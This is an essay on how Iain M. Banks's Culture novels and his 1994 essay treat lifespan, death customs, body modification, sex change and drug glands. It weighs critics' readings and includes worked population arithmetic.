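# Iain M. Banks on death, lifespan and body modification in the Culture

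## What is the Culture, and where does Banks describe how its people live and die?

Iain M. Banks (1954–2013) was a Scottish novelist who published general fiction as Iain Banks and science fiction as Iain M. Banks. Between 1987 and 2012 he wrote nine novels, a novella and two short stories about the Culture, a civilisation of humans and conscious machines that lives without money, scarcity or laws.

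In *A Few Notes on the Culture* (1994), the essay that describes the Culture most fully, Banks explained that seven or eight humanoid species, none of them from Earth, formed it as a loose federation in space about nine thousand years ago. Its population is now some thirty trillion, scattered thinly through our galaxy. Only a fraction of a percent live on planets. Most live on Orbitals, artificial rings about three million kilometres across that circle a star and spin roughly once a day, which creates both gravity and the cycle of day and night. People live on the inner surface, in mostly rural landscapes, with factories and fast transport underneath. A finished Orbital might hold fifty billion people. Some people live instead in hollowed-out asteroids or on ships, the largest of which carry millions.

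A Mind, a superintelligent machine, runs each large ship and usually each Orbital too. Banks compared a ship's Mind to the brain in a human body, because the Mind is the part that matters and the rest carries it about. No human captain gives it orders. Drones, independent machines of roughly human intelligence, are citizens like everyone else. Neither drones nor humans are needed to run a starship, and Banks gave them a status aboard "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". Seventeen years later, in *In conversation with David Conyers* (2011), he repeated the phrase about humans alone and added that they give the Minds a reason to live and something to do.

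In The Courier's *Author Iain M Banks on latest Culture novel Surface Detail*, Banks likened the machines to Greek gods, powerful and capricious, who enjoy playing with human lives. This fits poorly with the essay, which describes the machines as cooperative. The interview also directly contradicts the essay by placing the utopias on planets at the centre of the galaxy. The essay deserves more weight because Banks wrote it himself, while the interview is a quick sketch for newspaper readers.

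Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery. When a job needs intelligent supervision, a human or a drone provides it because they find the work interesting. Nobody is paid, because there is nothing to buy, and Banks described human labour in the Culture as "indistinguishable from play, or a hobby".

The Culture has manners instead of laws. People stop speaking to an offender, stop inviting them to social events, or publish sarcastic anonymous articles about them on the information network. A murderer gets an offer of treatment and a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Banks defined murder here as irretrievable brain-death, which implies that killing someone whom medicine can revive is a lesser offence. Politics consists of referenda. Anyone may call one on any subject, everyone affected has one vote, and a supervising machine usually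 carries out the result.

Banks also wrote, in brackets in his passage on death, that "nothing in the Culture is compulsory". The remark comes after he describes the usual life of three and a half to four centuries and the usual funeral, and before he lists what other people choose, such as biological immortality or Storage, a suspended existence with a wake-up date. It fits that context but is too strong as a description of the whole society. A murderer cannot refuse a slap-drone. Neighbours, usually with a Mind's help, may take over the supervision of a maltreated child. Contact, the part of the Culture that deals with other civilisations, will shadow anyone who flies off to become emperor of some backward planet. The freedom Banks had in mind lets people make choices about their own lives and bodies, as long as they don't hurt anyone else.

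### The essay and the books

On 10 August 1994, at Banks's request, Ken MacLeod posted "A Few Notes" to a discussion group on Usenet, a network of text forums older than the web. MacLeod is a science fiction writer and had been a friend of Banks since school. He said in a covering note that the text answered many frequently asked questions but was not a list of them. Banks allowed anyone to copy it for non-commercial use if they credited it. A 2004 American edition of his collection *The State of the Art* added an essay on the Culture.

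In the essay, Banks explained his own invention. He opened with the disclaimer that "the Culture doesn't really exist" and closed by admitting that the physics behind his starships was nonsense. In between, he sometimes argued about the real world in the first person, as when he called his belief in planned economies "a personal conviction" or judged artificial intelligence probably inevitable. Elsewhere he reported what Culture people do and think. The passage on lifespan and death, only four paragraphs long, consists almost entirely of such reporting. Banks wrote that people in the Culture regard death as part of life and find it bad manners to pretend otherwise. He never wrote there that he agreed. The rest of the essay makes it reasonable to guess that he did, but the passage alone does not establish it.

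The essay also predates most of the series, as Banks had published only four Culture books when MacLeod posted it. The table lists all ten, following SF Encyclopedia's *Banks, Iain M*, with what each adds about life, death and the body. Readers worked out most of the setting dates from clues in the text, so those dates are approximate.

| Book | Published | Set (CE) | What it contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
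| *Consider Phlebas* | 1987 | 1331 | A war story told from the side of the Culture's enemies |
| *The Player of Games* | 1988 | 2083–88 | A champion game-player, bored at home, goes to compete in a brutal empire |
| *The State of the Art* | 1989 (novella), 1991 (collection) | 1977 | A Culture crew visits Earth and studies people who cannot choose how long to live |
| *Use of Weapons* | 1990 | 2092 | A mercenary from outside the Culture takes immortality as the fee for his first mission |
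| *Excession* | 1996 | 1867 | The Minds come to the fore; a woman has held her pregnancy still for forty years |
| *Inversions* | 1998 | unspecified | Two people who seem to come from the Culture live unrecognised on a roughly medieval world |
| *Look to Windward* | 2000 | 2167 | Many people keep backups; some refuse them and risk permanent death for sport; a Mind ends its own life |
| *Matter* | 2008 | 1887 or 2167 | A princess turned Culture agent has a heavily altered body and once spent a year as a man |
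| *Surface Detail* | 2010 | 2767 or later | A murdered woman returns to life; some societies build virtual hells for their dead |
| *The Hydrogen Sonata* | 2012 | 2375 | A whole civilisation prepares for Subliming, which means leaving the material universe |

The 1991 collection also includes "A Gift from the Culture", a story about an emigrant who was born female and lives as a man. In *The Culture of 'The Culture'*, a doctoral thesis on the series, Norman notes that publishers generally leave the label "A Culture novel" off *Inversions*, though most readers count it as one. *The Hydrogen Sonata* is relevant to lifespan because it features the oldest person in the Culture, as the interviewer mentions in GamesRadar's *Iain M Banks Interview*.

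Banks's 1994 essay is probably a fair guide to the novels he wrote up to eighteen years later, because he thought his view of the Culture had changed little. Asked in Publishers Weekly's *Less Mainstream, More Significant* (2008) whether it had changed in twenty years, he answered "Not a great deal" and described the new details as a slow accumulation. His later comments on death support this. In 2011 he told Conyers that humans in the Culture generally live a few centuries and then die, that dying is "far from compulsory", and that there are various alternatives, which is also the essay's position.

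Banks wrote the series without a master document, saying in Hachette's *Iain M Banks talks to The View From Here* (2010) that "having no plan is the plan", and there are small inconsistencies. *Consider Phlebas* puts the population above eighteen trillion, as Norman points out, while the essay puts it at thirty trillion. Slow growth over the centuries could explain the difference, or Banks may have picked a new number. More importantly, the later novels treat backups as ordinary technology. The dead can be restored to a new body from a recording, so a fatal accident need not end a person's life. The essay mentions people who have their personalities copied into machines before they die, but not this kind of restoration.

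### Long fashions

Banks gave the Culture a history that moves in cycles, and its people have not always lived as they do in the novels. In some periods they joined themselves closely to machines. In others, which sometimes overlapped with these, heavy genetic alteration was the norm. At times people spent much of their lives in what he called cyberspace, and at times they changed themselves or their children so much that physically distinct sub-species appeared. Remnants of all this survive here and there. The stories are set in an era when people have returned, "probably temporarily", to something more "classical", with recognisably human bodies and a certain distance from the machines.

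The narrator of *Excession* recalls that people once took the form of birds, fish, balloons, snakes, bushes and small clouds of smoke, but that over the last thousand years or so most had gone back to looking like people. Physical tourism similarly shrank drastically just after virtual reality became good enough, then recovered. In the period of the stories, up to a tenth of the population may be travelling in space at once.

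"Temporarily" should be read on the Culture's timescale. If the return to human shape began about a thousand years before *Excession* and still holds in *Surface Detail*, it has lasted around nineteen centuries, or about five full Culture lifetimes. Banks told Roberts (2014), in a 2010 email interview for her doctorate on the Culture, that all the novels take place in a "stable, cruise-phase" state, thousands of years after the founding, when the vast majority of people are mostly human in form.

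His reasons for this were partly practical. He told Conyers that he had considered machine implants and uploaded minds, but had decided that purpose-built machines would always do that sort of thing better, so humans would try everything once and then mostly revert. He added that putting the experiments in the past was a good way of "future-proofing the stories". The essay instead explains the change as fashion, which comes and goes for no deep reason, so the strange bodies should one day return. There is much less reason to expect them back if people gave them up because machines had made them pointless. Banks never chose between the two accounts, and the essay's word "probably" allows for both.

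Banks tied some customs to the period of the stories, such as the convention that each person gives birth to one child. He put no such limit on the four-century lifespan, which he described as normal for people in the Culture. He mentioned it right after writing that the Culture had reached a rough steady state thousands of years ago, which should last for thousands of generations. That remark was about equality between the sexes and how much of their time people spend drugged, but its placement makes the four-century lifespan look more like a settled arrangement than a passing fashion. Banks did not say whether people handled death differently in earlier ages, when their bodies were stranger.

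### How far the Culture speaks for Banks

Roberts asked Banks how far his writing endorsed the Culture's point of view. "Probably too much", he replied. He had started out "bending over backwards" to give the other side in *Consider Phlebas*, where the Culture at first looks like the villain, "but, let's face it; La Culture: c'est moi". The hero of that book is a mercenary fighting for the Culture's enemies, whose viewpoint Banks used as a device but never shared. As SF Encyclopedia observes, early readers could not have guessed that the mercenary had picked the wrong side, because this was the first Culture novel to appear.

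When the interviewer in Time's *Iain Banks* asked whether the Culture was a utopia and whether he would move there, Banks wrote, "Good grief yes". In a CNN interview the same year, which the blog post *Would you like to live in the Culture?* (2008) quotes, he called it "my secular heaven" and said that it was his own utopia and that he had not surveyed what anyone else might want.

Banks had reservations about the Culture, mostly about what it does to others. Special Circumstances, the secret service inside Contact, sometimes does harm now to get a better outcome later. In GamesRadar's *From The Archives*, Banks called this a slippery slope, said many who ran the gulags had believed they were building a better society, and said he would like the Culture to live up to the principle that one should not do such things. He told Conyers that the Culture was "more of a symbol, not a blueprint",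 and in GamesRadar's *INTERVIEW Iain M Banks, Part One* he thought it vanishingly unlikely that anything like it would ever exist. None of these criticisms concerns the changes Culture people make to their own bodies, which he plainly liked. He told Conyers that drug glands, slower ageing, pain control and the ability to change sex were just things he "thought it would be cool to have". That remark covers living longer, but not the custom of dying after about four centuries.

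Banks's essay and interviews are therefore evidence of his own views, but he may have meant the reader to doubt what a character says. Early in *The Player of Games*, its hero, Gurgeh, tells a drone that "the individual is obsolete" and that life is so comfortable because nobody matters any more. Norman quotes the speech as though it described how the Culture works. But Gurgeh is bored when he says this, and his boredom drives the plot. In the essay, Banks wrote that people hate to feel useless and that a stable civilisation has to take this seriously. It is harder to tell when a narrator's statements reflect Banks's views. An appendix to *Consider Phlebas* names the wish not to feel useless as the one desire the Culture could not satisfy from within itself. Banks quoted that line to Roberts in 2010 as his own account of why the Culture meddles abroad, so here the narrator's view is also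 his.

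## What can Culture people change about their bodies, and what does Banks say it is for?

Banks wrote that virtually everyone in the Culture carries the inherited results of genetic manipulation in every cell, and he thought this arguably the most reliable sign that someone belongs to the Culture. The thousands of alterations include minor ones, such as skin that toughens without blistering and a filter that protects the brain from blood clots. The more important ones give people a better immune system, sharper senses, freedom from inherited disease, and the ability to recover fully from wounds that would kill or maim an unmodified human.

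People are also more intelligent than their original genes would have made them, though Banks says the gain is not immense. A passage in *Use of Weapons*, quoted in Vint's *Problematic Selves and Unexpected Others* (2000), explains why. Drones and Minds would always be stronger and cleverer, so it made no sense to breed humans for either quality. It did make sense to breed them for pleasure: "What else was the human form good for?" Most people accordingly have altered sexual organs that heighten pleasure, and drug glands in the central nervous system that release mood- and sense-changing compounds on command. To use one is "to gland". The drugs have no unpleasant side effects and are not physiologically addictive.

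The glands have practical uses too. Leach (2018), in *Iain M. Banks*, quotes a passage from *The Player of Games* in which up to three hundred compounds are available. Gurgeh, the champion game-player, glands one called Sharp Blue, which makes complicated things seem simple. Few people bother with it, because it takes concentration to produce and gives no direct pleasure. In *Matter*, Djan Seriy Anaplian, a princess turned Culture agent, glands quickcalm during a traumatic event. Norman explains that this postpones her emotional reaction until she is out of danger.

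People can also switch off pain, at least in theory. Roberts pointed out to Banks that a character in *Consider Phlebas* falls while climbing and lies in pain for a day. Banks replied that some people lack the full set of alterations, some choose not to use what they have, and the system does not work perfectly in everyone. He compared switching off pain to ignoring a red warning message in a car, since something is still wrong and needs repair. He said some people find the warning almost as distressing as the pain.

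Women ovulate only when they want to. Up to a certain stage of pregnancy, a woman can reabsorb the fetus, abort it or pause its development. Anyone can change sex by running through an elaborate "thought-code" in a trance, or by consistently wanting to, even unconsciously. The change takes about a year.

In *Excession*, a couple combine these powers in a practice called Mutualling, which Norman describes in detail. Genar-Hofoen makes Dajeil pregnant. Before the fertilised egg reaches her womb, she begins to turn into a man, while he turns into a woman. The egg stops dividing but stays alive in her ovary, which becomes a testicle. Dajeil, now male, then makes Genar-Hofoen pregnant and changes back. If Genar-Hofoen also delays the second egg, the two pregnancies can develop in step and end at the same time. Dajeil thinks this more romantic and symmetrical than the usual way. But Genar-Hofoen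 is unfaithful, Dajeil attacks him, and the fetus he is carrying dies. Dajeil's control over her body lets her put off a decision about her own pregnancy almost indefinitely, and she pauses it for forty years, living alone aboard a ship and still unsure how she feels about the child.

People inherit most of these powers but can give them up later. Some adults prefer to be closer to human-basic for aesthetic or philosophical reasons. In *The State of the Art*, Linter has his alterations removed so that he can live on Earth.

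Banks admitted that the power to change sex or get drunk by thought was partly wish-fulfilment. He defended it by arguing that granting wishes is one of civilisation's strongest drives and arguably one of its highest functions. We already wish, he noted, to live longer, more comfortably and with less anxiety than our ancestors did. He also claimed that these two powers have "more serious functions" because they let a society see when it is treating people badly.

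### Changing sex as a test of equality

Banks's argument about sex runs as follows:

1. Anyone can change sex easily, without equipment or payment.
2. If society treats one sex better, more people will move to that sex than away from it.
3. Over time, the numbers will become visibly unequal.
4. This will build up pressure to change society.
5. The pressure will last until the sexes are equal in treatment and in number.

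Some invented numbers show how quickly the imbalance could appear. Suppose a population begins with equal numbers of men and women, and each year a net 1% of the worse-treated sex switches. After ten years, that sex makes up 50 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 45%, of the population. On an Orbital with fifty billion people, the net movement in the first year alone would be 250 million, which everyone would notice. The drift could level off, because some people switch the other way. If 2% of the worse-treated sex and 1% of the better-treated sex switch each year, the worse-treated sex settles at one third of the population.

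All this works only if nobody can stop people from changing sex. In *The Player of Games*, the Empire of Azad does stop them. It has three sexes, one of which holds all the power. Vint quotes the novel's explanation that Azad has had the technology to change sex for centuries but has made it illegal. Azad's rulers would have good reason to fear the kind of count Banks had in mind. In the Culture, people's own bodies make the change, which is much harder to ban or ration than treatment at a clinic.

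It is harder to tell from the novels whether people would change sex for advantage. Dajeil does it for love. Yime Nsokyi, who works for a specialised branch of Contact in *Surface Detail*, has had herself made neuter to show dedication to her job, although she still thinks of herself as female and can reverse the change. Gurgeh has never changed sex because he isn't attracted to men. His friend Yay finds this strange and calls him a little "primitive", so most people must try it. Djan spends a year as a man and learns a great deal about herself and other people. At first the changes sometimes appal her, and she relies on people who have already changed sex.

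Djan does once think about sex and advantage. Only men can inherit the crown among her people, the Sarl, and she jokes to herself about going home as a man to claim it. Banks's argument depends on this motive, but she has it only when thinking about an unequal society outside the Culture. If the Culture already treats the sexes equally, as Banks believed, few people there would have it. The novels are therefore consistent with his argument but do little to test it.

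The narrator of *Excession* says that some people alternate between the sexes all their lives and some settle in between, but most eventually return to the sex they were born with. This attachment to their birth sex wouldn't affect the ratio of the sexes in an equal society, but in an unequal one it would keep many people in the worse-treated sex, so the ratio would understate the injustice.

An imbalance would also not show why people were changing sex. The Culture has fashions in bodies that last for centuries, and being female might simply become popular for a while. Numbers could also be equal in a society that treated both sexes unfairly. If it gave men more power and women more safety, as many people might change in one direction as in the other.

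Norman objects that Banks confuses sex with gender. A person who changes sex may keep much the same sense of who they are, so a count of male and female bodies could miss prejudice against, for example, feminine behaviour in people of either sex. The objection fairly limits the argument, but it doesn't refute the narrower claim that people would change out of a badly treated sex.

Banks's argument is weakest in assuming that an imbalance between the numbers of men and women would lead to reform. People who can escape bad treatment by changing sex have less reason to fight it, and those who don't change have fewer votes as their numbers shrink. Banks seems to have noticed this weakness, because he wrote that pressure for change would "presumably" build up. The custom that each person gives birth to one child may be a better safeguard against unequal treatment. Anyone born male who follows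 it must spend some time as a woman, so most people would know from experience how each sex is treated.

### Drugs as a test of ordinary life

The argument about drugs has the same form. Everyone can change their mood at will, free of charge and without becoming physically addicted. So if most people spend most of their time drugged, they must prefer it to ordinary life, which shows that something is badly wrong with ordinary life. Society will then try to improve it.

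The argument depends on the absence of addiction. On Earth, heavy drug use may show only that people can't stop. Banks mostly removed that explanation by ruling out physiological addiction, though he said nothing about habit. But the drugs might still be so good that people would prefer them even to an excellent life, in which case we would learn little about the world from heavy use. Banks assumed that a good enough reality can compete with the drugs. Gurgeh's behaviour offers some support for this, because he could gland something pleasant whenever he is bored but looks for a harder game instead.

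People who dislike how their sex is treated stay unhappy until they change sex or society changes, but people who gland away their unhappiness have little reason to complain or ask what caused it. Banks's comparison between pain and a car's warning message applies here too, because the message is useful only if the driver pays attention to it, and a contented, drugged population may not. Someone sober would have to notice the problem. In the Culture that would probably be the machines, though Banks wrote only that "one would hope" such a society would try to make reality more appealing.

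His test is also crude, because a society fails it only if most people are drugged most of the time. The Culture would still pass if a miserable 5% of its people spent their whole lives glanding.

Banks nevertheless credited mechanisms like these with the Culture's long steady state. The novels show that steady state but not how it came about, so readers have to take his word for the cause. He may also have invented the powers first and found social uses for them later, since he told Conyers he simply thought they would be cool.

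### Do altered bodies make people too alike?

Vint finds the Culture attractive but calls it "too easy a utopia". She thinks it removes discrimination by removing differences. Interbreeding and cosmetic changes erase racial distinctions, and people can change sex whenever they like. She prefers Octavia Butler's *Xenogenesis* novels, in which humans and aliens must struggle to live together while remaining different. Leach also says the Culture achieves equality through sameness.

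Banks's essay gives this criticism some support. He conceded that the people on an average Orbital would seem relatively homogeneous to us, with few children and few who look old, though a scattering of people with extreme bodies would help compensate. Norman notes that in *Matter*, Djan finds the Culture's people almost uniformly beautiful and healthy.

Norman still thinks Vint overstates her case, because some characters keep visible signs of age. He points to an elderly-looking man with long blond hair in *Surface Detail*, and to the Culture's oldest citizen in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, whose body has shrunk and whose skin has turned dark red-brown. Both books appeared after Vint wrote her thesis, which covers only the first three novels. Norman's example from an earlier novel, *The Player of Games*, is weaker. The woman he cites is well into her second century and has white hair, but it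 has always been white. His examples show that the Culture allows people to look old, but not that many do.

The disagreement depends on whether a difference still counts once anyone can give it up. Vint acknowledges that the Culture keeps male and female bodies, but she worries that people there never have to learn to respect a difference they can't change. The argument about changing sex relies on people leaving the group that society treats badly, and then on society noticing, so it doesn't require them to learn that respect.

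Vint also thinks Banks kept old ideas about what is natural. She cites his remark that a mother will usually avoid changing sex during her child's first few years, which she takes to imply that women are naturally suited to motherhood. The remark is weak evidence for this, because Banks assumes that mothers do sometimes become men, and the only reason he gave for waiting was a joke about confusing the child. Norman suggests that "mother" may be shorthand for whoever gave birth. There is better evidence for Vint's view in the later interview with Roberts, where Banks called the Culture more feminine than male and reasoned from the premise that women are generally more caring and less aggressive. But he also said that people in the Culture would find such judgements puzzling, because easy sex change and sexless Minds make gender "pretty much irrelevant".

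Her other main criticism is that Banks treats the body as "little more than a container" for the self. She bases this on his comparison of a ship's Mind to a human brain, with everything else as mere transport. Roberts similarly asked Banks how the body could be mere transport if changing its sex mattered so much. Banks saw no contradiction. He said he had meant that a ship's Mind is a person, not a crew member awaiting orders. You could regrow a limb and remain yourself, but if you regrew your brain without the information it had held, you would be someone else. He said embodiment still mattered "vitally", which was why most Culture people had kept a broadly human form.

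Vint and Leach both call Banks's view Cartesian, after Descartes, who held that mind and body are separate substances. The label doesn't quite fit, because Banks located the self in information held by a physical brain. Vint is more accurate when she says that he made the rest of the body replaceable. In *Use of Weapons*, the Culture gives the mercenary Zakalwe a new body after he is beheaded, yet he still feels a scar from his childhood. Vint argues from this that the body matters more than Banks allows in his essay. Banks could have replied that Zakalwe kept his head, and the memory of the scar with it.

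According to Norman, Jude Roberts answered Vint in her doctoral thesis by arguing that Banks presents people as fundamentally vulnerable, not as detached, rational minds in charge of interchangeable bodies. Elsewhere she applied the idea to Zakalwe, whose performance as an invincible action hero hides his vulnerability. But Zakalwe comes from outside the Culture, so his case shows little about how its alterations affect people who grow up with them. Dajeil is a better example because she has all the usual control over her body, and betrayal still leaves her isolated for forty years.

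### Would humans need different genes?

Both of Banks's social arguments assume that people who see something wrong will fix it, but he doubted that humans would. He told Roberts that our species is too prone to irrationality, xenophobia and violence, and not critical enough of authority, and that gene sequences may be behind these traits. He said humans would probably have to alter their own genes before they could achieve any utopia, though he would love to be proved wrong.

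This was a stronger claim than it may sound, because Banks was talking about what he called a practical utopia, meaning any society that does its best for everyone with whatever it has. Even hunter-gatherers could manage one, so greater wealth or better machines would not be enough. In the same interview, however, he said that we might stumble into utopia by muddling through, possibly with the help of machines smarter and more decent than we are. He never reconciled this hope about the very long run with his view of human nature as it stands.

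Norman goes further and writes that Banks imagined a future in which people switch off the genes for traits such as racism, an idea that the political theorist Francis Fukuyama considered very unlikely to work. The essay's list of alterations covers health, healing, pleasure, intelligence and reproduction, but includes no changes to traits such as racism, kindness or tolerance. The essay says only that the Culture is fundamentally rational, which may mean that humans could not create a society like it.

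Vint warns against trying to solve social problems "through biology alone". Her warning applies better to this interview than to the essay, where Banks attributes much of the Culture's solution to abundance, life in space and cooperative machines. Even in the interview, Banks didn't think genes settled everything. He said they create no culture directly, and the question was how much they determine and how much comes from chance and individual thought. Finding out would take experiments, and he was glad he wouldn't be on the ethics committee deciding whether to allow them.

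## Why do Culture people die after about four centuries when they could go on?

Banks wrote in "A Few Notes" that humans in the Culture normally live for 350 to 400 years. They grow up at roughly our pace until their mid-twenties, age very slowly for the next three hundred years, then age more quickly and die. On these figures the slow ageing ends at about 325, which leaves 25 to 75 years of old age, not very different from ours. He did not explain why ageing speeds up. A society that can hold a body near its mid-twenties for three centuries could presumably do so for longer, and a few lines later he listed biological immortality among the things people may choose.

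A Culture person who does nothing about it therefore dies at about four centuries. The essay doesn't mention boredom, suicide or a lifespan of five hundred years, though some readers remember Culture people living that long and then choosing euthanasia, usually out of ennui. Norman writes that people stop their life-extension treatments when they feel ready, or skip old age and pick a date, but Banks mentioned no treatments that anyone could stop. Norman may be generalising from Zakalwe, who did need treatment because he was an outsider. The difference matters because people tend to accept the default. If Culture bodies lasted indefinitely and people had to ask for death, many more might live on.

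At the usual funeral, friends gather round the body and a drone sends it instantly through hyperspace into the core of the local sun. Banks wrote that the body's particles take a million years to reach the surface, where they may still be shining after the Culture has gone. Burial and cremation are less common.

### What people can choose instead

The simplest alternative to dying is to stay on the plateau, but this protects people only from ageing, and the universe will end eventually. In the invented cosmology at the end of the essay, Banks put younger universes inside ours and remarked that anyone who could keep crossing into the next one would be truly immortal.

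The longest life in the novels belongs to Ngaroe QiRia in *The Hydrogen Sonata*, who claims to have been present when the Culture began, some ten thousand years earlier. Banks told GamesRadar that the plot needed an ancient secret and "a semi-mythic figure" to link its events to the Culture's founding. QiRia's fame also suggests that few of the people who chose immortality have kept to it, since he would not seem semi-mythic if the Culture were full of citizens thousands of years old. Most must change their minds, die in accidents or leave some other way.

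Other people have their personality copied into a machine and, in Banks's words, "die happy feeling they continue to exist elsewhere". Banks did not say whether they are right. He thought the self lies in the information a brain holds, which gives the copy a good claim to be the same person. But if the copy is made before death, two people have that claim until the original dies.

Storage doesn't add to a person's waking life, but sleepers don't age, so they can spread their four centuries awake over as much time as they like. Banks imagined some who wake once a decade, a century or an aeon, and others who sleep for exponentially longer each time. Someone who sleeps for one year, then two, then four, and spends a year awake after each sleep, will age only thirty years in a billion. In *Excession*, as Norman notes, people enter Storage at a certain age or when they have "just grown tired of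 living". Some want to come back when something especially interesting is happening, and others want to wake after a hundred years for a single day.

Perosteck Balveda, a Culture agent in *Consider Phlebas*, asks to sleep after the Culture's war with the Idirans, an expanding religious empire. She is to be woken only when the Culture can prove statistically that the war was justified, meaning that Idiran expansion would probably have killed more people than the fighting did. She wakes more than four centuries later, along with several million others who set the same condition. After a few months she ends her own life, and her body goes into her home star. Her death, in the first Culture novel, may be where some readers got the idea of euthanasia. But she was young in waking years, and the war seems to be her reason.

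Backups protect against accidents, since the dead can wake in a new body or a virtual world. In *Look to Windward*, people who refuse a backup and take up dangerous sports are known as "disposables". In *Surface Detail*, Lededje Y'breq is backed up without being asked. She is a slave in a society outside the Culture, and a visiting ship secretly fits her with a device that records her mind. After her owner murders her, she wakes aboard a Culture ship.

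Someone with a backup who dies of old age at 380 could wake in a young body and start again, so if they die for good, they must have turned revival down. Death is therefore much more of a decision in these books than in the essay.

People can also leave the material universe by Subliming, which Banks described to Roberts as disappearing into a state of pure energy, in the tiny extra dimensions that string theory proposes. He insisted it was "definitely not any sort of religious nonsense". Civilisations usually Sublime as a whole. The Culture has put it off for now because it wants to stay and make the physical universe a better place, and Banks called Subliming ultimately selfish. He never said the same of someone who dies at 390 with centuries of useful work ahead, though the charge might seem to apply. One difference is that the Sublimed, unlike the dead, apparently gain something by leaving.

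### The reasons Banks gave

In the essay, Banks wrote that Culture people see death as giving shape to life. The familiar argument is that people with limited time have to choose what to do with it, and their choices make one life different from another. But a life of eighty or four thousand years would also have a shape, so this can't explain why the Culture settled on four hundred. Culture people also insist that death is natural, which is odd when they have put off old age by three centuries.

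Banks says it is bad manners to pretend that death is unnatural, which carries more force in the Culture than it would elsewhere, since the Culture has manners instead of laws. Only the pretence is rude, so an immortal who made no such claim would apparently offend nobody. Some readers conclude that the old face immense pressure to kill themselves, but Banks did not write that.

Norman quotes Banks speaking more bluntly at a public question session in London on 6 October 2012. Banks said people in the Culture would eventually "get bored with it" and "want to have an end". He also said that anyone there could live forever, but that this would "take up a lot of real estate" and that "people end for ecological reasons". *The Hydrogen Sonata* had come out two days earlier. The review *The Hydrogen Sonata by Iain M. Banks* (2015) calls the novel "suffused with death" and with questions about how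 and when to leave life. Banks did not learn that he had terminal cancer until March 2013.

*In conversation with Stuart Kelly* (2013) records Banks, a few weeks before he died, mocking the idea that anyone's individual consciousness matters so much to the universe that it must survive at all costs. He called this self-obsession "a bit pathetic". He was criticising religion and did not mention the Culture's customs. Applied to the Culture, his argument would show that nobody is owed endless life, but that is no reason to refuse it when it is freely available. Banks himself wanted more time, and told Kelly that he would have loved to know what is happening in the oceans of Jupiter's moon Europa and to see astronomers look for signs of life on planets around other stars. A Culture lifespan would suit someone who wants much more life than we get but does not want to live forever.

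### Do long lives become boring?

Banks's fiction gives mixed evidence on whether Culture people get bored with life. In *The State of the Art*, Li, a member of the Culture crew, starts a Boredom Society, later renamed the Ennui League, because he thinks boredom is an underrated part of life. Norman takes the joke to mean that Culture people would have to manufacture boredom to feel it. Yet some of the sleepers in *Excession* have grown tired of living. Both could be true if the Culture offers enough to keep people interested for a few centuries but not for several thousand years.

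The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in 1973 that an endless life would become intolerable. His example was a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has been 42 for three hundred years, no longer cares about anything, and refuses the elixir that keeps her alive. Williams thought endless life would be worth wanting only if the person living it remained the same person and the life appealed to them as they are now. These conditions are hard to meet together, because people whose characters stay the same will eventually have done everything that matters to them. If they change enough to stay interested, they may become someone else, whose future happiness gives the present person no reason to go on.

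Three hundred years at one age is almost exactly the length of the plateau in a Culture lifespan. Banks was studying philosophy at university around the time the essay appeared, but there is no evidence that he took the number from it.

Norman applies both conditions to the novels and finds that Zakalwe fails them. At 220, with the body of a man of about thirty, Zakalwe is still tormented by what he did in his youth, and he lives under the name and identity he took from his foster-brother. But his misery comes from guilt, not from the length of his life, and by Culture standards he is only two-thirds of the way through his plateau. He reappears in *Surface Detail*, at least 675 years later, as Vatueil, a soldier who dies repeatedly in a virtual war. On one mission an incomplete copy of him has to fight. When a doctor asks whether he feels he is being punished, he answers "Borderline". Even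 so, unless he spent long periods in Storage, he has lived for about nine centuries, which would be strange if his life held no appeal. Norman suggests that immortality may be his penance.

Norman thinks QiRia meets both of Williams's conditions. Tefwe, an agent who knew him long ago, never doubts that he is the same man. Studying music and sound still gives him a purpose, and he understands them more deeply than one ordinary lifetime would have allowed. But a friend's recognition is weak evidence of identity, and QiRia has deliberately given up some of his past. His eyes held the memory that everyone in the novel is looking for, and he had them removed. Discarding memories may be how a person lasts ten thousand years, but Williams's first condition, that the survivor be the same person, limits how much he can discard.

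### Would the Culture run out of room?

The numbers in Banks's essay are enough to test his later remark about real estate, though he did not do the calculation himself. In a steady population of 30 trillion people who each live for 400 years, 75 billion die every year (30 trillion ÷ 400). People born male also follow the one-child custom, so births replace those who die and each generation is as large as the one before.

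Suppose that nobody dies but everyone still has only one child. Births stay at 75 billion a year, so the population grows from 30 trillion to 60 trillion in 400 years and 90 trillion in 800. At 50 billion people to an Orbital, the Culture would need to build one and a half Orbitals a year. By Banks's figures, the matter in one planet the size of Earth would make 1,500 of them, enough for a thousand years.

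The Culture would not even need to take planets apart to build Orbitals, because Banks wrote that the loose comets and asteroids in an average solar system almost always contain enough material for at least one. Our galaxy has at least a hundred billion stars. If most of them have such debris, it would last for more than sixty billion years, several times the age of the universe. Demand would be lower still if Banks's figure of thirty trillion people includes machines, which he counted as people.

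Space becomes a problem only if immortals keep having children. If everyone had another child every four centuries, the population would double each time, and the same supply of debris would run out in about eleven thousand years, not much longer than the Culture has existed. People who live forever could avoid this by stopping at one child, so it is a poor reason for them to die. Banks may have been thinking more of restraint than of shortage, since he also described the Culture as having a "galactic ecological awareness" and a dislike of waste.

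### Should the Culture cure the wish to die?

Some readers find the custom appalling and call it "deathism", the belief that death is good or proper rather than a problem to solve. Their argument is strongest when the reason for dying is boredom. If a midlife crisis drove more than a tenth of people to kill themselves at forty, while the rest lived happily past eighty, we would spend tens of billions looking for a cure. The Culture has much better tools. It could remove stale memories or use drug glands to restore a sense of wonder. At the very least, it could urge everyone to leave a backup in cold storage, which would feel no different from death but would allow them to be revived.

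The essay partly supports these critics. Banks wrote that the Culture's machines design new machines to want to live and to find existence rewarding. The Culture therefore knows how to make minds that are unlikely to tire of life, but does so only for machines, not for humans. The design doesn't always work, since a Mind in *Look to Windward* ends its own life out of guilt over the people it killed in a war.

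A few readers suspect that the Minds shaped the custom on purpose, as they shaped Marain, the Culture's language. In *The Player of Games*, the drone that accompanies Gurgeh knows that Culture people who don't use Marain for a long time think and act differently. Banks told Roberts that the Culture wanted a language that was free from cultural bias but also encouraged people to think clearly, rationally and even humanely, and he admitted that this made it "not really culturally neutral at all".

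So the Minds influence how people think, but that doesn't show that they taught people to die after about four centuries, and nothing in Banks's essay or interviews suggests it. They would seem to gain little, since a growing population would use so little matter. They would also be unlikely to offer immortality, Storage and backups to people they wanted to be rid of. The default lifespan probably influences people more than their language does.

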